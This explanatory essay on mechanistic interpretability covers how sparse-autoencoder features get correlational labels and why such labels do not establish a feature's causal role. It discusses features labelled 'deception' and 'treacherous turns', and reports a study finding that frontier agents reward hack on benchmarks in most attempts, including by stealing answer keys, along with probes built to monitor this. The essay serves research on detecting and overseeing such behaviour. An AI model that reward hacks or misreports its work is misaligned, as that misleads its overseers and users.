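# What Correlational Feature Labels Can and Cannot Tell Us About a Model's Function

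## How features get their labels, and what "function" means

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. It does this by arithmetic on long lists of numbers, using billions of numerical weights that nobody sets by hand. Training adjusts these weights until the predictions are good, but they come with no explanation of what they do. Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that tries to find parts of a network that people can understand and work out what those parts do. One of its main products is a catalogue of *features*, internal quantities that rise and fall with the input, each with a short description such as "Golden Gate Bridge" or "errors in code". Researchers usually arrive at the description by looking at the inputs on which the feature is active. Such a description may not establish how the feature affects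 the model's output, which is most troublesome when the description is a word like "deception".

### Activations, neurons and directions

A model cuts its input into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, often several thousand long, which the model's layers update in turn. The numbers that a part of the network produces for a given input are that part's *activations*. A *neuron* is a single unit inside a layer, and its activation is a single number. A *direction* is more general. It defines a weighted sum of many activations, with fixed weights, such as 0.3 times the first minus 0.1 times the second and so on. For each token, this sum is one number, which can be high on some inputs and near zero on others, just as a neuron's activation can.

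In 2023, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 write descriptions of the neurons in the much smaller GPT-2, according to *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025). But many neurons respond to mixtures of inputs, which can be impossible to capture in a short label. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

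The standard explanation is *superposition*. A network can represent more features than it has neurons if each feature uses its own combination of neurons, and the overlaps do little harm as long as few features are present at once. Bricken and colleagues show with a small calculation that mixed neurons can reduce a model's loss (the penalty for poor predictions) even without superposition. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of context, A to D, each followed by a different token, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly there and has to guess among three tokens everywhere else, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Because training reduces the loss, it favours the neuron that fires on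 both contexts, even though they are unrelated.

For this reason most researchers now label directions. Most of these directions do not correspond closely to single neurons. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) sampled features from a commercial model in *Scaling Monosemanticity* and found that 82% had no neuron in any earlier layer whose activation correlated with the feature's at more than 0.3. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 2026 essay presented as a working hypothesis, that researchers can study neurons as they are. The essay estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative half of a neuron's range) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and that only 2–4% are still not understood. It describes most apparent mixtures as extensions of a single theme, as when a neuron for the letters "iy" grew to cover "diy" and then "do it yourself".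 But a neuron's label, like a direction's, usually comes from the inputs that activate it, so the same question about function applies to both.

### The sparse autoencoder

The usual tool for finding directions is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second and much simpler network that researchers train on activations recorded from the first. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. In the notation of Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, and with the encoder in its most common form, the two halves are

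$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = b + Dz.$$

Here $h$ is the activation, a list of $d$ numbers taken from one place in the model for one token. The encoder multiplies $h$ by a matrix of learned weights, $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$, and adds a list of learned offsets, $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$. ReLU then sets every negative number to zero, giving $z$, a list of $m$ numbers, where $m$ is usually much larger than $d$. The entry $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$. The decoder matrix $D$ has $m$ columns, and column $D_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. The decoder multiplies each column by its feature's activation and adds the results to a constant list $b$, producing $\hat{h}$, an approximation of $h$. If features 12 and 907 are the only active ones, then $\hat{h} = b + z_{12}D_{12} + z_{907}D_{907}$.

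Training chooses the weights that make the following loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|h-\hat{h}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i\,\right].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all recorded activations. The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second adds up the feature activations, so it penalises an SAE that switches on many features at once, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty relative to reconstruction accuracy. Templeton and colleagues multiply each $z_i$ in the penalty by the length of its direction, because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by shrinking $z_i$ and lengthening $D_i$ to match. Other designs drop the penalty and keep only the $K$ largest feature activations.

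Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

The SAE is trained to reproduce $h$, and its loss doesn't depend on the model's output or on whether later layers use $D_i$. Bricken and colleagues point this out and see it as an advantage, because a feature's downstream effects can then serve as an independent check. But it also means that a low loss doesn't guarantee that the model uses any given entry in the dictionary.

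### From a numbered direction to a label

A trained SAE delivers thousands or millions of numbered directions and no names. Labelling them by hand would take far too long, so researchers have automated the work. *Subject model* and *explainer model* are the terms that *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) uses for the model under study and the model that writes the descriptions. The procedure for text goes roughly like this:

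1. Run a large body of text through the subject model and its SAE, and record how active every feature is at every token. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses articles totalling about 500,000 tokens.
2. For each feature, collect the passages on which it is most active. The same study takes up to ten of these. It also sorts all the nonzero activations by strength, cuts them into four equal groups and takes five passages from each. A passage consists of the token in question and up to 32 tokens before it.
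3. Show the passages to the explainer model, typically with the active tokens marked, and ask what they have in common.
4. Store the answer as the feature's label, often next to a score for how well it predicts the feature's activation on fresh text.

The selection in the second step strongly affects the label. Templeton and colleagues found a feature whose strongest activations were essentially all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, while its weaker ones included other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. An explainer model that is given only the top ten passages will label such a feature more narrowly than its full behaviour warrants. In the recipe above, every passage also stops at the active token, so the explainer model has no information about what the subject model predicted next, or what it would have predicted with the feature switched off.

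Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, therefore call this kind of interpretation correlational. They argue that even an accurate description cannot specify what changes in the model's computation when the feature is active or suppressed. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, also object to relying on outside observation, and propose a method that needs no passages. They inject a feature's decoder direction into a language model and train the layers after it to describe the direction in words. This bases the label on the part of the feature that acts on the model. But the layers that produce the description have been specially trained to do so, and the unmodified layers may treat the same direction differently.

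Correlational labels are still useful. Templeton and colleagues liken them to helpful variable names, which let a person search millions of features for the few worth studying. But a label can be wrong, just as a variable called `total` may not hold the total. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a feature description as a hypothesis, and distinguish descriptions that predict what will activate the feature from those that predict what the feature will contribute to the output. The pipeline above produces descriptions of the first kind.

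### A feature with the label "deception"

Templeton and colleagues report features in Claude 3 Sonnet for "treacherous turns", "biding time / hiding strength" and "secrecy or discreetness". The passages behind these features are fairly ordinary, though the names sound alarming. The top examples for treacherous turns include a company that changes its behaviour once an acquisition is complete, a platform that brings in advertisements after it becomes dominant, and a prosecutor who is free to go back on a promise. The examples for biding time include a character who has waited years for revenge.

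A feature of the same family might be labelled "deception" because the passages that activate it most strongly are all about people lying: a con man, a cover story, a husband with a secret. If it becomes strongly active while the model is writing a progress report for a user, the model may be composing a falsehood. The label would fit equally well if the model had come across a false statement in the files it is summarising, or were about to tell the user that it has hidden nothing. Templeton and colleagues suggest a similar benign use for a neighbouring feature that represents harmful AI, which the model might use when explaining that it is trained to be harmless. They also caution that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things.

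### Three senses of "function"

Ask what the function of the "deception" feature is, and there are at least three things the question could be about.

A feature's function can mean its *detection role*, which is what it responds to in the input or context, or its *causal role*, which is the difference it makes to later computation and to the output. The two roles correspond to different parts of the SAE. Liu and Deng write that a feature's encoder weights read from the model's activations and its decoder direction writes back into them, and that a feature may be interpretable on either side without the other. They tested this by measuring how well each side lines up with recognisable tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, features in the earliest layers line up strongly with input tokens and hardly at all with output tokens. The match with input tokens is negligible after the first third of the network,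 and by the last layer more than half of the features line up with output tokens. This split depends on the architecture, since it does not appear in two Gemma-2 models that use the same table of numbers to represent input and output tokens.

Templeton and colleagues distinguish between what a "code error" feature responds to and how it affects the model's output. The feature fires on a misspelt variable name in Python, C and Scheme, on division by zero and on invalid function arguments, but not on a typo in an English sentence. They conclude that it represents a broad variety of errors in code, but note that these observations show only what the feature responds to, not whether it has an effect. To test for an effect, they changed the feature's activation. When they forced it to three times its maximum on a program without a bug, the model produced an error message anyway. When they forced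 it strongly negative on a program with a bug, the model gave the output that correct code would have produced. These experiments showed that the feature's causal role matched its detection role rather well.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a component's causal role from its *causal relevance*. If altering a component changes the output, the component is causally relevant, but the same change may be compatible with several accounts of what the component does. For example, if removing a "deception" feature makes false statements rarer, the feature may have been helping to construct them, or it may have been tracking what the listener believes, which both lying and teaching require.

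In the remaining, historical sense, a feature's function is what training selected it for. Philosophers of biology have argued for decades over a similar distinction. The Brains Blog's *Rethinking Biological Functions* explains that on the causal role account, a function is any causal role that a trait plays within a complex system. *Functions Drives Structural Development*, also on The Brains Blog, credits this view to the philosopher Robert Cummins, writing in 1975. The rival account counts only those effects of a trait that "have in the past contributed to the selection of organisms with that trait", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* puts it. On this account, the heart's function is to pump blood and not to make a thumping noise, because only pumping explains why there are hearts.

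Neural networks don't reproduce, so the backward-looking account has to be broadened to cover them. Garson's *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* partly does this by dropping the requirement of reproduction and requiring only that an activity contributed to its bearer's "differential retention, within a population". Training does strengthen whatever lowers the loss, but it does so by adjusting one set of weights, and there is no obvious population of rival features from which the better ones survive. An SAE feature also has two training histories. The model's training shaped the activations, and the SAE's training picked out this direction because it helped to reconstruct them. It makes sense to say what a feature was selected for only if the direction already mattered in the model before the SAE was trained.

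Despite those reservations, the historical sense is useful because it can differ from the other two. Templeton and colleagues observe that training on varied text should produce features like theirs, since such text includes many stories of people betraying each other. The "deception" feature may exist because it helped predict what liars in novels say next. That history does not settle what the feature does later, when the model writes progress reports. For questions of safety, the present effect is what matters, so "function" without qualification will mean causal role from here on.

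### Editing a running model

Researchers study a feature's causal role by changing the feature while the model runs and observing the effect. Three kinds of edit are common. *Ablation* removes a feature's contribution by setting the feature to zero, to its average or to its value on an unrelated input. *Patching* replaces an activation from one run with the corresponding activation from a run on another input. *Steering* adds or amplifies a feature.

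For SAE features a single formula, which Lamsiyah and colleagues give, covers all of them:

$$h' = h + D(z' - z).$$

The researcher picks new feature activations $z'$, and the model continues from $h'$ instead of $h$. Ablating feature $i$ to zero means setting $z'_i = 0$, which subtracts $z_iD_i$ from the activation and leaves the rest unchanged, including the part of $h$ that the SAE failed to reconstruct. In patching, $z'_i$ comes from another run, and in steering it might be five or ten times the feature's largest value on ordinary text. Each kind of edit can mislead researchers in its own ways.

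Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and ablated each active feature in turn. The five features that mattered most for the answer "Sacramento" had labels for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. Someone ranking features by activation would have had trouble finding them, since the Lakers feature was only the 70th most active and the California feature the 97th. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effect. The researchers admit that the prompt is somewhat cherry-picked, so these ranks are weak evidence of how large the mismatch between activation and effect is in general.

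### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply these levels to interpretability in *Position*, using a model's refusal of harmful requests as their example. Let $x$ be a prompt, $h$ the model's internal representation at some layer, and $y$ the outcome, with $y = 1$ if the model refuses.

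At the level of association, we ask whether $h$ predicts refusal, that is, whether $p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$. If it does, we can say that refusal is decodable from this layer. According to Joshi and colleagues, we cannot also say that the model represents refusal there or that the layer computes it. An earlier layer may encode a different concept that influences both $h$ and the refusal. For instance, if earlier layers encode that a prompt mentions weapons, many later activations will predict refusal without contributing to it.

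An interventional question is about what happens when an experimenter sets the representation to a chosen value $\tilde{h}$. Pearl writes this as $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde{h}))$, where "do" means that the value comes from the experimenter rather than from the model's ordinary processing. If refusals become more or less frequent, we can conclude that intervening at this place changes refusal under the tested conditions. We can't conclude from this alone that the place is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the result will hold for new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

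Counterfactual questions concern a single case. For example, if a model complied with a harmful request on a particular prompt $x_0$ while in the internal state $h_0$, which change to $h_0$ would have made it refuse? The answer supports a claim about that run only. Applying it to other prompts requires a model of how the parts of the computation depend on one another. Researchers can find out what a particular alteration would have done by replaying the same prompt with the same weights and that one change, but this only covers alterations they have tried. Joshi and colleagues define the counterfactual level by interventions that nobody has observed, and they consider claims about those largely unverifiable without controlled supervision.

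Evidence from one level does not justify claims at the next. For the "deception" feature, the associational question is whether it is more active when a text concerns lying. The interventional question is whether ablating it makes false statements rarer across some set of prompts. The counterfactual question is whether the progress report would have been accurate if the feature had been silent, which is what anyone investigating an actual incident would most like to know. Joshi and colleagues place automated feature descriptions at the level of association, because a good description distinguishes the contexts that activate a feature from those that do not, but leaves the feature's causal role unconfirmed. They compare the situation to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet. Two features could likewise share all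 their top passages and push the output in opposite directions, and collecting more passages would not reveal the difference.

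## What an accurate label establishes

Suppose an explainer model reads the passages that activate a feature and labels it "words about lying". The label implies a prediction that, on new text, the feature will be active where the label applies and inactive elsewhere. Researchers can test this prediction without editing the model, and a label that passes is evidence about what the feature detects. The strength of this evidence depends on which texts they use and which other labels would have passed the same test.

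### How researchers score a label

To check a label, researchers give it to another language model, the *scorer*, which predicts the feature's activations without seeing them. They then compare the predictions with the recorded activations. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes several versions of this test. In *simulation*, the scorer predicts how strongly the feature is active at a given token. The usual score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is chance. Simulation takes a lot of compute and needs a large scorer model, so newer methods give the scorer simpler tasks. In *detection*, the scorer says whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage. In *fuzzing*, researchers highlight some tokens in a passage, and the scorer says whether those tokens activate the feature.

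A label can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. If a feature is active only on the word "hereby", the label "legal language" will do well on detection, because the scorer will pick out the contracts. It will do worse on fuzzing, because the label doesn't indicate which word in a contract activates the feature.

These tests all use existing text. In *generation*, a language model writes new passages to fit the label, and researchers measure whether the feature is active on them. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren et al., 2025) likens generation to precision (the share of predicted cases that are real) and detection and fuzzing to recall (the share of real cases that the label covers). For example, if a feature is active on any mention of dogs, the label "animals" is too broad. It fails on generation because many of the new passages will be about horses or cats. The label "poodles"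 is too narrow. It passes generation but fails on detection because the scorer will reject passages about terriers. A label needs to pass both kinds of test before anyone can trust its boundaries.

A coherent feature can get a low score because the explainer described it badly. Paulo and Belrose therefore tried a test with no label. They looked at five passages at a time, four that activated a feature and one that did not, and tried to find the odd one out. Over 56 features from a small language model, they were right 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They were right 78% of the time when the passages came from the feature's strongest activations. Most of these features responded to something a person can recognise, at least when strongly active.

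### A worked detection score

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tests a feature's label on 50 passages that activate the feature and 50 random passages that do not. The label's score is the fraction of these 100 passages that the scorer classifies correctly. Suppose a feature is active on one token in a thousand, and the scorer gets 45 passages of each kind right. The label then scores 0.90, which is also the average the paper reports for a fully trained SAE.

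We can now apply the label to a million tokens of ordinary text, assuming for simplicity that the scorer judges one token at a time and keeps the same error rates.

| | Feature active | Feature silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label fits | 900 | 99,900 | 100,800 |
| Label does not fit | 100 | 899,100 | 899,200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The label fits 100,800 tokens, and the feature is active on only 900 of them. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of tokens on which the feature is active, $t$ the share of active tokens that fit the label and $f$ the share of silent tokens that fit it, then

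$$P(\text{active} \mid \text{label fits}) = \frac{t\,\pi}{t\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)} = \frac{0.9 \times 0.001}{0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.1 \times 0.999} \approx 0.009.$$

More than 99% of the label's positive predictions are false alarms. The balanced test didn't show this because it made active passages as common as inactive ones. Judging whole passages lowers the share of false alarms, but it remains high. If active tokens were scattered at random, about 3% of 32-token passages would contain one, and there would still be more than three false alarms for every correct prediction.

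Even a perfect score on the fifty silent passages would not show that half of the label's token-level predictions are correct. That would require a false alarm rate $f$ of about 0.09% or less, and fifty passages are too few to measure a rate that small. A label with a false alarm rate of 5% would get all fifty right about one time in thirteen.

In the table, the label fits 90% of tokens when the feature is active, so someone who sees a "lying" feature activate can be fairly confident that the text has to do with lying. When the feature is inactive, the label still fits 10.0% of tokens, compared with 10.1% of all tokens. An inactive feature is therefore almost no evidence that lying is absent, even though the label scored 0.90.

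Random passages are also an easy test, because few of them nearly fit the label. For a feature labelled "deception", fifty random web pages will mostly be things like recipes and football reports, and the label "crime fiction" might do just as well on them. Lamsiyah and colleagues grade a feature description as weakly supported if it rests on selected activating examples, and as moderately supported if it predicts where the feature is active and where it is silent on unseen text. For stronger support, they want difficult negative examples and a check that the description separates the feature from similar ones.

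### Labels that fail as descriptions

Researchers knew about the danger of looking only at top examples before SAEs became popular. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues collected the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, an early language model. A neuron's top sentences from one collection of texts often shared an obvious theme, but its top sentences from another collection could share a quite different theme that was just as obvious. Someone who saw only one of these lists would have labeled the neuron confidently. The themes differed partly because each collection covers only a narrow range of the sentences people can write.

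Labels for SAE features have a milder form of the same problem. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham and colleagues scored labels on random text alone and on a mixture of random and top-activating text. Scores were markedly lower on random text alone, but they were still higher than those of the baseline methods, so the labels had captured something beyond the top examples.

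Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, looked for individual failures in public SAEs for Llama 3.1. A feature near the end of the network was labelled "references to coffee", but it responded to the token "coff", so it was also active on "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead. A feature labelled as being about Morocco responded in the same way to "mor", including in "morsel" and "morals". Another, labelled as being about drinks, particularly wine and coffee, was inactive on the word "coffee" alone but became active after "cup of", even when the text described a cup of poison. In the most extreme case, a feature with a label about climate change was active on 96.67% of all tokens. Ronge and colleagues picked these cases by hand and also found features whose labels fit well,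 so the study does not show how common such errors are. But the coffee label could easily pass an ordinary detection test, since people write about coffee far more often than about coffins.

Even a correct label may not identify a single feature. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 hand-labelled features from two language models. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82% shared a label with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 features. On average, knowing a feature's label leaves about as much uncertainty over which feature it is as a choice among seven candidates. Many of the features come from the same area of grammar, so overlap is more likely than in a random sample. McCann expects machine-written labels to overlap at least as much but has not tested this.

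Detection can't reveal the overlap, because it compares each label only with its own feature. McCann's remedy is to give the scorer pairs of passages, one that activates the feature and one that activates only a close neighbour, and ask which fits the label better. A label that is equally true of both features would score about 0.5. The overlap matters because features with the same label can behave differently. Ronge and colleagues found three features labelled exactly "references to coffee", in different layers, with different activation patterns and different effects on the output. The claim "the model uses its coffee feature here" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer specifies which feature.

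The boundary between two features is sometimes arbitrary. In *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three experts reviewed an SAE with 16,384 features, using software that extended their judgements from about a hundred features to the rest. One expert noticed a feature that was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but seemed to skip "state", which had a separate feature. Each label looked fine on its own, and the expert noticed the problem only when reading the two features side by side. Splits of this kind were rare, affecting between 18 and 57 features, depending on the expert.

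Kim and colleagues also tested whether fixed score thresholds could replace the experts, using 233 features the experts had reviewed. Of the features with no coherent pattern, the thresholds classified 58% as well explained and only 10% as noisy. The reference answers came from one of the researchers with help from a language model, and the 233 features included many hard cases, so 58% is not an estimate for the whole dictionary. Still, a feature can get a respectable score even when a careful reader finds no pattern in its activations.

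Scores also vary for reasons unrelated to the feature. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored the same features repeatedly while changing one part of the procedure at a time: the collection of texts, the random draw of examples, the explainer model, or the wording of the label. They then measured how much of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between features, where 1 means every feature keeps its score and values near 0 mean the scores are mostly noise. For detection, the steadiest of the four scoring methods they tried, the value was 0.82 in one subject model and 0.93 in the other when they reworded the label, but only 0.18 and 0.07 when they drew new examples from the same texts.

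Some of the variation between text collections may be legitimate, since a feature for programming terms should behave differently on Wikipedia and on code. But scores also changed between draws from the same collection, which this can't explain. With simulation and detection, the ten best-scoring features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as two random selections would, or less. So a single score is poor evidence about a single label, and a researcher who picks the "most interpretable" features for further study is partly selecting by chance. Average scores were steadier, and for detection in one model they stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across all four text collections. Differences between SAE designs, which many papers use these scores to measure, accounted for less of the variation than the choice of procedure did.

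### Scores on networks that have learned nothing

A high average score across many features might seem to show that an SAE has found what the model learned in training. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by applying the whole procedure to networks with random weights. They used the Pythia family of language models, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and trained SAEs on several versions of each:

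- the ordinary trained model;
- the same model with every weight replaced by random noise of the same mean and variance;
- a version with random weights that kept the trained tables for turning tokens into lists of numbers and back;
- the model as it stood before its first training step;
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random numbers for every token, so that the same word looked different each time it appeared.

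They scored 100 features from each SAE by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. But in the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones.

A network with random weights may have features that people can describe because the text itself supplies the structure. Any given word or topic is rare, so the network's input may already be a sum of a few directions out of many, $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions, $z$ records which of them are present, and $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. If a layer multiplies $x$ by a random matrix $W$, the result is $(WD)z + W\varepsilon$. This changes the directions but not $z$, so an SAE can still find a direction that is active on one particular word. Real layers do more than multiply by a matrix, and Heap and colleagues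 found in toy experiments that a random network may also add such structure of its own. They leave open which effect dominates.

Korznikov and colleagues did the reverse, keeping a trained subject model, Gemma-2-2B, and restricting the SAE. One version had random decoder directions that never changed. Another had random values for the encoder weights that determine when each feature is active. The mildest restriction let the decoder directions move during training but kept each at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). Labels for this version scored 0.88 on average, against 0.90 for a normal SAE. The restricted SAE also matched the normal one, at 0.73 against 0.72, on a test of editing facts, such as moving Paris to Japan without changing the language its people speak.

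The mild handicap still leaves training plenty of room, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine similarity of 0.6 to some direction at right angles to that point. The stricter versions accounted for only about 60% of the variance in the activations, against 85% for a normal SAE, and with a random encoder only about 30% of features had labels that scored above 0.7. An experiment on artificial activations, which Korznikov and colleagues built from 3,200 known directions, is more damaging for SAEs. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, all four SAE designs accounted for about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and the best recovered 43%.

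These results show that a high average label score does not establish that the features are a dictionary of things the model has learned, though the labels themselves can still be accurate. In a random network, a feature labelled "the word 'because'" may well be active on exactly that word, which would make the label correct. Removing the feature would probably change the output, but the output is gibberish either way. A correct label can therefore describe a feature that does nothing useful.

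Similar average label scores do not show that trained and random networks contain the same kinds of features. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spread over different tokens. In the random networks, features were mostly active on one or a few tokens. In the trained model, the spread grew from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers respond to more abstract properties. This measure used only activations on text, so correlational evidence could distinguish the networks even though the average label score did not.

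### When prediction is enough

Some tasks, such as searching for features, don't require knowing what a feature does. A researcher who wants features related to medical advice can search a catalogue for that phrase, open the twenty best matches and read their passages. A wrong label among the matches wastes a minute, but a misleading label on a relevant feature is a more serious problem because the feature never appears in the results. Comparing models is another such task, as the measure of token spread shows, provided that the comparison uses a quantity that would differ if the models did.

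Monitoring is the use with the most at stake. A good example is *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire. Reward hacking means earning the reward for a task without doing what the task was meant to require, for instance by stealing the answer key. Goodfire ran three of the most capable open models on three common benchmarks for AI agents and found reward hacking in 50–96% of attempts. The count covers a broad range of conduct, such as copying a remembered solution when told to work one out.

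Goodfire's researchers then looked for an internal signal that accompanies the behaviour. Using simple, artificial pieces of code, they found a direction by *difference in means*, which takes the average activation over examples with some property and subtracts the average over examples without it. To check what the direction meant, they looked at which texts from the internet activated it most. One was about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests rather than to be fast. Another described an image-processing system that cheated by hiding information it would need later. Goodfire then built *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's activations. It reports that the probes catch cases missed by a second language model reading the first one's written reasoning, and that they generalise well beyond their training data.

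The top texts are correlational evidence. Neither is code, so the direction is unlikely to be merely tracking some quirk of the artificial code. But both texts are about cheating, and a model can read about cheating without doing it, so they don't establish that the model "knows" it is cheating in the sense of the title. The direction can still be useful for monitoring, even if it doesn't cause reward hacking, as long as its signal is high during reward hacking and low otherwise. Researchers can measure that directly.

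How often a probe's flags are correct also depends on the base rate. Suppose a probe flags 90% of attempts that involve reward hacking and 10% of those that don't. If half of all attempts involve reward hacking, nine in ten flags are correct. If only one attempt in a thousand involves it, fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. A probe that works well on benchmarks where reward hacking is common would need a much stricter threshold in a setting where it is rare.

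In 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues took the practical side of this argument further. They proposed that interpretability researchers choose test tasks on which success would bring them closer to their ultimate goals, and judge methods by results on those tasks. Improvements in reconstruction error or label scores would no longer count as progress. Joshi and colleagues summarise this position and dispute part of it. They agree about reconstruction error and label scores, and the random baselines support both groups on this point, but they disagree about how far success on a test task generalises.

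Joshi and colleagues reply that a result on a test task supports a conclusion about other conditions only if it rules out internal explanations that would produce the same success on the test but fail under those conditions. They point to probes built on SAE features, which other researchers found to fail when the kind of input changed. In their view, the training data did not determine which features should carry over, so there was no reason to expect the probes to rely on the right ones.

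Reward hacking shows how this could happen. Models often cheat when a task is impossible, so a direction that tracked "this task can't be done" would also predict cheating, perhaps very well on a benchmark full of broken tasks. Goodfire suggests using its probes to find and fix such tasks. Once developers had fixed them, a probe that relied on impossibility would miss the remaining cheats, on tasks the model could have done honestly, and would wrongly flag a model whenever it honestly reported being stuck. Goodfire's evidence that its probes generalise counts against this worry, but it covers only the conditions the company tried. The pragmatic position is strongest when someone keeps checking the probe against new cases whose true status is known, and weakest when the probe's success changes the model or its tasks, as it is meant to during training.

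## Why detecting something differs from acting on it

Anyone who treats a feature's label as an account of what the feature does is making an argument in three steps:

1. The feature is active when X is present.
2. So the feature represents X.
3. So the model uses the feature to handle X.

Step 1 is an observation that a good detection test can confirm. Step 2 is riskier because the feature may track something that merely tends to accompany X, as the "coffee" feature tracked the letters "coff". More varied test texts can catch many such errors. But even if step 2 is correct, step 3 does not follow, because we could know exactly what activates the feature without knowing what later layers do with its activation.

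### Two units with the same label

Imagine a small network that reads a text and issues a warning if the text is deceptive. It contains two units, A and B, each of which is either on (1) or off (0). Each is on for 95 of 100 deceptive texts and for 5 of 100 honest ones. The network computes

$$y = w_A a_A + w_B a_B, \qquad w_A = 0, \quad w_B = 1,$$

where $a_A$ and $a_B$ are the two activations, and it issues the warning if $y$ is above ½. An explainer model would label both units "deceptive text", and both labels would score 0.95 on a balanced detection test. Removing the units has very different results.

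| | Warnings on 100 deceptive texts | Warnings on 100 honest texts |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 95 | 5 |
| Unit A removed | 95 | 5 |
| Unit B removed | 0 | 0 |

Unit A detects deception exactly as well as unit B, but the network doesn't use unit A's output. A unit's incoming weights determine what activates it, and its outgoing weights determine how it affects the rest of the network. A correlational label depends only on the incoming weights.

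Observing the output as well still doesn't show whether a unit contributes to it. If A and B make their mistakes independently, the network issues a warning on 90.5% of the texts that turn A on and on 9.5% of those that leave it off. Unit A therefore predicts the warning very well, even though it doesn't contribute to it.

Training can leave a good detector unused if another detector makes it redundant. If A is right on some texts where B is wrong, the network could reduce its errors by relying on both, and training will tend to increase $w_A$. But if A and B are on for exactly the same texts, A adds nothing. Any two weights that sum to 1 then give identical outputs and an identical loss, and only an intervention can distinguish one pair of weights from another.

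*Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (Menon, Krueger and colleagues, 2024) describes features that behave much like unit A. The researchers trained small two-layer language models on artificial languages. One language consists of arithmetic expressions with the operator written first, so the model has to track how many more expressions it needs to complete the sequence. An SAE feature was active exactly when this number was one. The researchers gave the model unfinished sequences and held the feature at its maximum, at zero, or at the negative of its maximum. In the four examples they report, the sequences needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions, and the model wrote the right number at every setting. In a language modelled on simple English, they found a feature that was active only on adjectives. Changing it had essentially no effect on the mix of parts of speech or on how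 many sentences were grammatical.

These experiments show that changing the feature alone makes no difference. The model may keep the same count in several features, in which case this one could still contribute alongside the others. Even so, step 3, as people would normally understand it, fails for the adjective feature, because adjusting the feature doesn't control the model's grammar.

### Selectivity and importance

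A similar question arose earlier for image classifiers. Morcos and colleagues, in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), asked whether the units with the clearest preferences are the ones a network depends on most. The usual measure of such a preference is *class selectivity*,

$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation on the class of images that activates it most and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average over all other classes. A unit that is active only on pictures of cats has a selectivity of 1, and a unit with no preference has a selectivity of 0. A unit near 1 is the kind that is easiest to label.

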